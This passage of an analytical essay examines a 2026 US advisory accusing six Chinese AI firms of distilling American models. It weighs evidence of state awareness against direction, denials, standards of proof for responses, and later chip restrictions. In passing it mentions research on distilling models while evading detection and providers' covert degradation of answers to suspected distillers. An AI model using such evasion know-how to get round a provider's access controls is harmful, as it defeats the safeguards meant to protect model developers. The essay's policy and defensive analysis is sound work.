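The error does not clear DeepSeek. When R1 was new, OpenAI complained about distillation and said that it and Microsoft had closed accounts used to attempt it, although it declined to describe its evidence against DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). But the error weakens the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek trained before most of the models on the list existed. DeepSeek had also stated in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

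People outside government can check very little of the advisory apart from such public details. A mistake in one of these details is a reason to be more cautious about the rest of the advisory.

### Awareness, encouragement and direction

The agencies claim only that the government was likely aware of the company's activity, which does not mean that it approved of the company's actions, let alone ordered them. They refer to the government's "awareness" in one place and its "knowledge" in another, without specifying which officials knew, what they knew or when.

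It matters when Chinese officials learned of the campaigns, because by July 2026 they would almost certainly have known about the allegations. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their accusations public in February, and China's commerce ministry was answering questions about Kimi K3 by July. A claim that officials knew about the campaigns in late 2024 would be much more significant, but it would need evidence from inside the companies or the government.

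SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the activity, and infer that it was aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also warns against treating awareness as direction. CyberScoop, however, describes distillation as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, because it means officials did something to make the activity more likely.

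The probability that officials knew about a campaign can be very different from the probability that they ordered it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they knew and, if they knew, a 20% chance that they ordered it. The chance that they ordered it is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14%. An analyst could correctly judge it likely that officials knew about the campaign and unlikely that they ordered it.

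According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026 describe ways to distil leading models' reasoning, and some focus on avoiding detection. Many of the researchers working on evasion belong to institutions connected with the army, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This makes it more plausible that parts of the state wanted distilled models, but it does not connect those researchers to the accounts that the six companies allegedly used.

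Just Security argues that the US government should act because distilled capabilities could reach China's military and intelligence services. This argument could be right even if no official ordered any of the campaigns, so it is not evidence of who was responsible for them.

To establish that a state directed the copying of a model, investigators would want evidence such as an order from a ministry, a state contract that required distilled data, or officials choosing which American models to copy. State funding for a laboratory would be weaker evidence, since the laboratory might have decided for itself how to use the money.

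### Denials and silence

China's embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the ministry did not answer the accusations against individual companies or dispute the account of how they routed their requests. The Next Web also reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

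In a longer reply on 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and that distillation was a neutral method that developers everywhere used. It accused the US of double standards, because American companies' own research reports describe extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also objected to American companies' geographic restrictions on customers, and suggested the advisory was meant to endorse these "unfair terms".

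China's Ministry of Commerce had used the same two arguments in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation of American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the second does not support the first, because if distillation is widespread, Chinese companies probably do it too.

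The complaint about double standards has some force against people who object to distillation itself, but less against the agencies, which accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to evading access restrictions. An American company that distils an open Chinese model as its licence allows is not evading any restrictions.

Denials and silence are weak evidence of guilt or innocence. A government would probably reject an accusation whether it was true or false, and a company's lawyers might advise silence in both cases. If 95% of guilty companies and 90% of innocent ones would decline to comment, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. A specific answer would be more useful. DeepSeek, for instance, could point out the impossible dates, and any of the companies could let an auditor examine its training data.

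### How much proof each response needs

Publicly naming an actor requires no fixed standard of proof. An agency or company can decide for itself when it is confident enough, but it risks its reputation if it is wrong. The responses that may follow have different requirements.

| Response | Whom the evidence must identify | How strong it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | The account | Enough to satisfy the provider's own terms |
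| Sue for damages in a US court | A defendant who is legally liable | More likely than not |
| Prosecute in a US court | A particular person or company | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Add a company to the US Entity List | The company | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts |
| Hold a state responsible in law | A state, and its link to the people who acted | No single standard; very high for the gravest charges |

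A provider can ban an account without knowing its owner's name. This makes a ban the easiest response to justify, but mistakes still harm customers. Suppose that 2,000 of a provider's 100,000 busiest accounts are being used to distill its model. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 1,800 accounts correctly and 980 wrongly, so about 35% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers.

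The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld reports that they advise against telling those users. A distiller who knew about the change could look for a way around it. But an innocent customer would also receive worse answers and, unlike a customer who loses an account, wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. A provider should therefore want stronger evidence before secretly degrading a customer's answers than before asking the customer for identification.

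A plaintiff can sue before it knows the defendant's name, as Microsoft did when it sued ten John Does, but it must eventually identify a defendant and a legal wrong. Transfer stations make both difficult. The reseller running one may have accepted the provider's terms, but the laboratory that received the answers never had a contract with the provider. An intellectual-property specialist in China told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had preferred lobbying to litigation because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit could also require Anthropic to show the defendant some of the evidence it has kept private.

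In a criminal case, prosecutors would need to prove what a particular defendant did and intended. The metadata that led Anthropic to individual researchers might help start an investigation, but prosecutors would still have to show that those researchers were using the accounts.

The US government can impose sanctions on a company by adding it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on the list. To add a company, the government must have reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The government can therefore act on risk, without proving a past offence in court, and it can rely on classified information.

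A government may have enough evidence to act against a company and still choose not to. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved blacklisting the companies in June 2026, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The absence of sanctions is therefore weak evidence that the case against a company is poor.

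International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's, but under the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required the state to have "effective control" of the particular operations. The court found that American funding, training and equipment for the Contra rebels did not make the United States legally responsible for everything they did.

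Awareness falls well short of this. A state can also become responsible if it acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own, but China has denied that the conduct took place. Defending distillation in general does not amount to adopting a particular campaign.

Knowledge could matter under another rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. To rely on this rule, the United States would have to show that Chinese officials knew about the campaigns and could have stopped them, and that the campaigns violated the rights of the United States itself. Breaking a company's terms of use does not obviously violate those rights. States disagree about how far this duty applies to activity on computer networks.

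### What has followed

The April memo promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A Lawfare column described being "underwhelmed" by these proposals and noted that the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had begun within weeks of the memo. In June a presidential memorandum instructed agencies to partner with companies against malicious distillation, Caixin Global reports.

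The industry was divided over tougher measures. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, and favoured narrow legal and commercial remedies. Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes open models, so both have commercial reasons to oppose broad restrictions, just as Anthropic has reasons to support them.

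Technical defences may have had the most direct effect. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%, and that they might block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). These measures can work without identifying the laboratory behind an account.

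Threats of sanctions continued. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and in October it said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

In November the US government restricted access to chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that limits sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. On 24 November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List, along with six companies affiliated with the data-centre operator Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*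 (2026) reports that the stated reason was the risk that these companies would divert advanced chips to China, so the listing is not an official finding that Alibaba distilled Claude.

The chip restrictions could hurt the accused laboratories more than the accusations have. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because the restrictions apply to whole countries, they can have this effect without anyone proving who sent the requests to Claude.
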